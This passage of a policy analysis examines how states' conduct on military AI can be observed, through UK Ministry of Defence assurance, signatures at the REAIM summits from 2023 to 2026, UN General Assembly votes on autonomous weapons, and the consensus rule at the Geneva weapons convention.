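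Outsiders cannot tell whether Britain's Ministry of Defence follows its own rules on AI. Naming officers responsible for AI was an easy step. Stronger evidence would be the number of projects those officers have stopped, the number that went ahead without meeting every requirement, and the contents of the yearly statements of assurance. The counts alone would reveal nothing useful to an enemy, and members of parliament could ask for them. Until the ministry releases such figures, British conduct on AI belongs with the cases outsiders cannot observe, and detailed rules should not count as proof that the forces obey them.

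### Signatures at the military AI summits

A government's decision whether to sign an international text is also a form of conduct. Signing is a slightly bigger step than writing a sentence in a strategy, because officials have to clear it, other states can see who signed, and campaigners can quote it later. Since 2023, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced texts for governments to endorse. SIPRI (2025) lists the first two alongside the American-led Political Declaration of 2023.

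| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60, out of more than 90 present | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Declaration on military AI | 35, out of 85 present | No | No |

In A Coruña, 41 per cent of the states present signed, compared with about two-thirds in Seoul. None of the texts is legally binding, and the 2026 text repeated familiar principles, such as human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and robust testing. Because signing commits a state to so little, a refusal is more informative than a signature.

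The American refusal to sign in Spain is the most informative, because the United States had signed twice before. It fits other American conduct in 2025 and 2026, including the vote against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI. The refusal does not cancel any domestic rule, so Directive 3000.09 still binds American forces.

China's refusal is harder to interpret. China calls for meaningful human control at the UN, so it could have signed a statement about human responsibility without changing its position. But the Lieber Institute notes that China has consistently treated the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the proper forum for autonomous weapons, so it may have been rejecting the venue. Some of the other 48 states that left without signing may have had similar objections, or needed their cabinets to approve the text first.

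### Votes in New York and consensus in Geneva

Votes in the UN General Assembly have an advantage over signatures because every member can take part and the record separates opposition from abstention. Its First Committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 votes in 2023 and another with 161 in 2024. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that 156 states backed the 2025 resolution. Support was broad but fell slightly each year. The wording also changed each year, so a state that stopped voting in favour may have objected to a new paragraph.

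The 2025 resolution called on members of the Convention to complete a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The expert group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but two months later the review conference did not agree to negotiate. This is not a breach, since "with a view to" does not commit members to a date or even a result.

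The vote also makes support for starting negotiations soon look wider than it was. Campaigners counted 76 states in favour of starting them in September 2026. Even if all 76 had voted for the resolution, at least 80 other supporters had not joined the call. Some of those had no say in the matter, because the Convention has only 128 members. For the others, voting yes in New York committed them to little, since the resolution could not start negotiations without the consent of Russia and the United States in Geneva.

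The consensus rule in Geneva hides most governments' positions. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations at the November 2026 review conference, while JURIST blamed both Russia and the United States. The previous review conference, in December 2021, also failed to start treaty talks, and The Japan Times (2021) blamed Japan, the United States and other countries. A government that shares Russia's view can stay quiet and let Russia take the blame, and its silence would look the same as support for a treaty. A consensus meeting is therefore evidence only about the states that object openly, and researchers need other sources for the rest.

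At the 2021 conference, the members told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". At the 2026 conference they again chose "elaborate" and again required consensus, but the object of the verb changed from measures of any kind to a single instrument. A comparison of the verbs alone would miss this change. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the 2026 result a "significant achievement", though António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by 2026.
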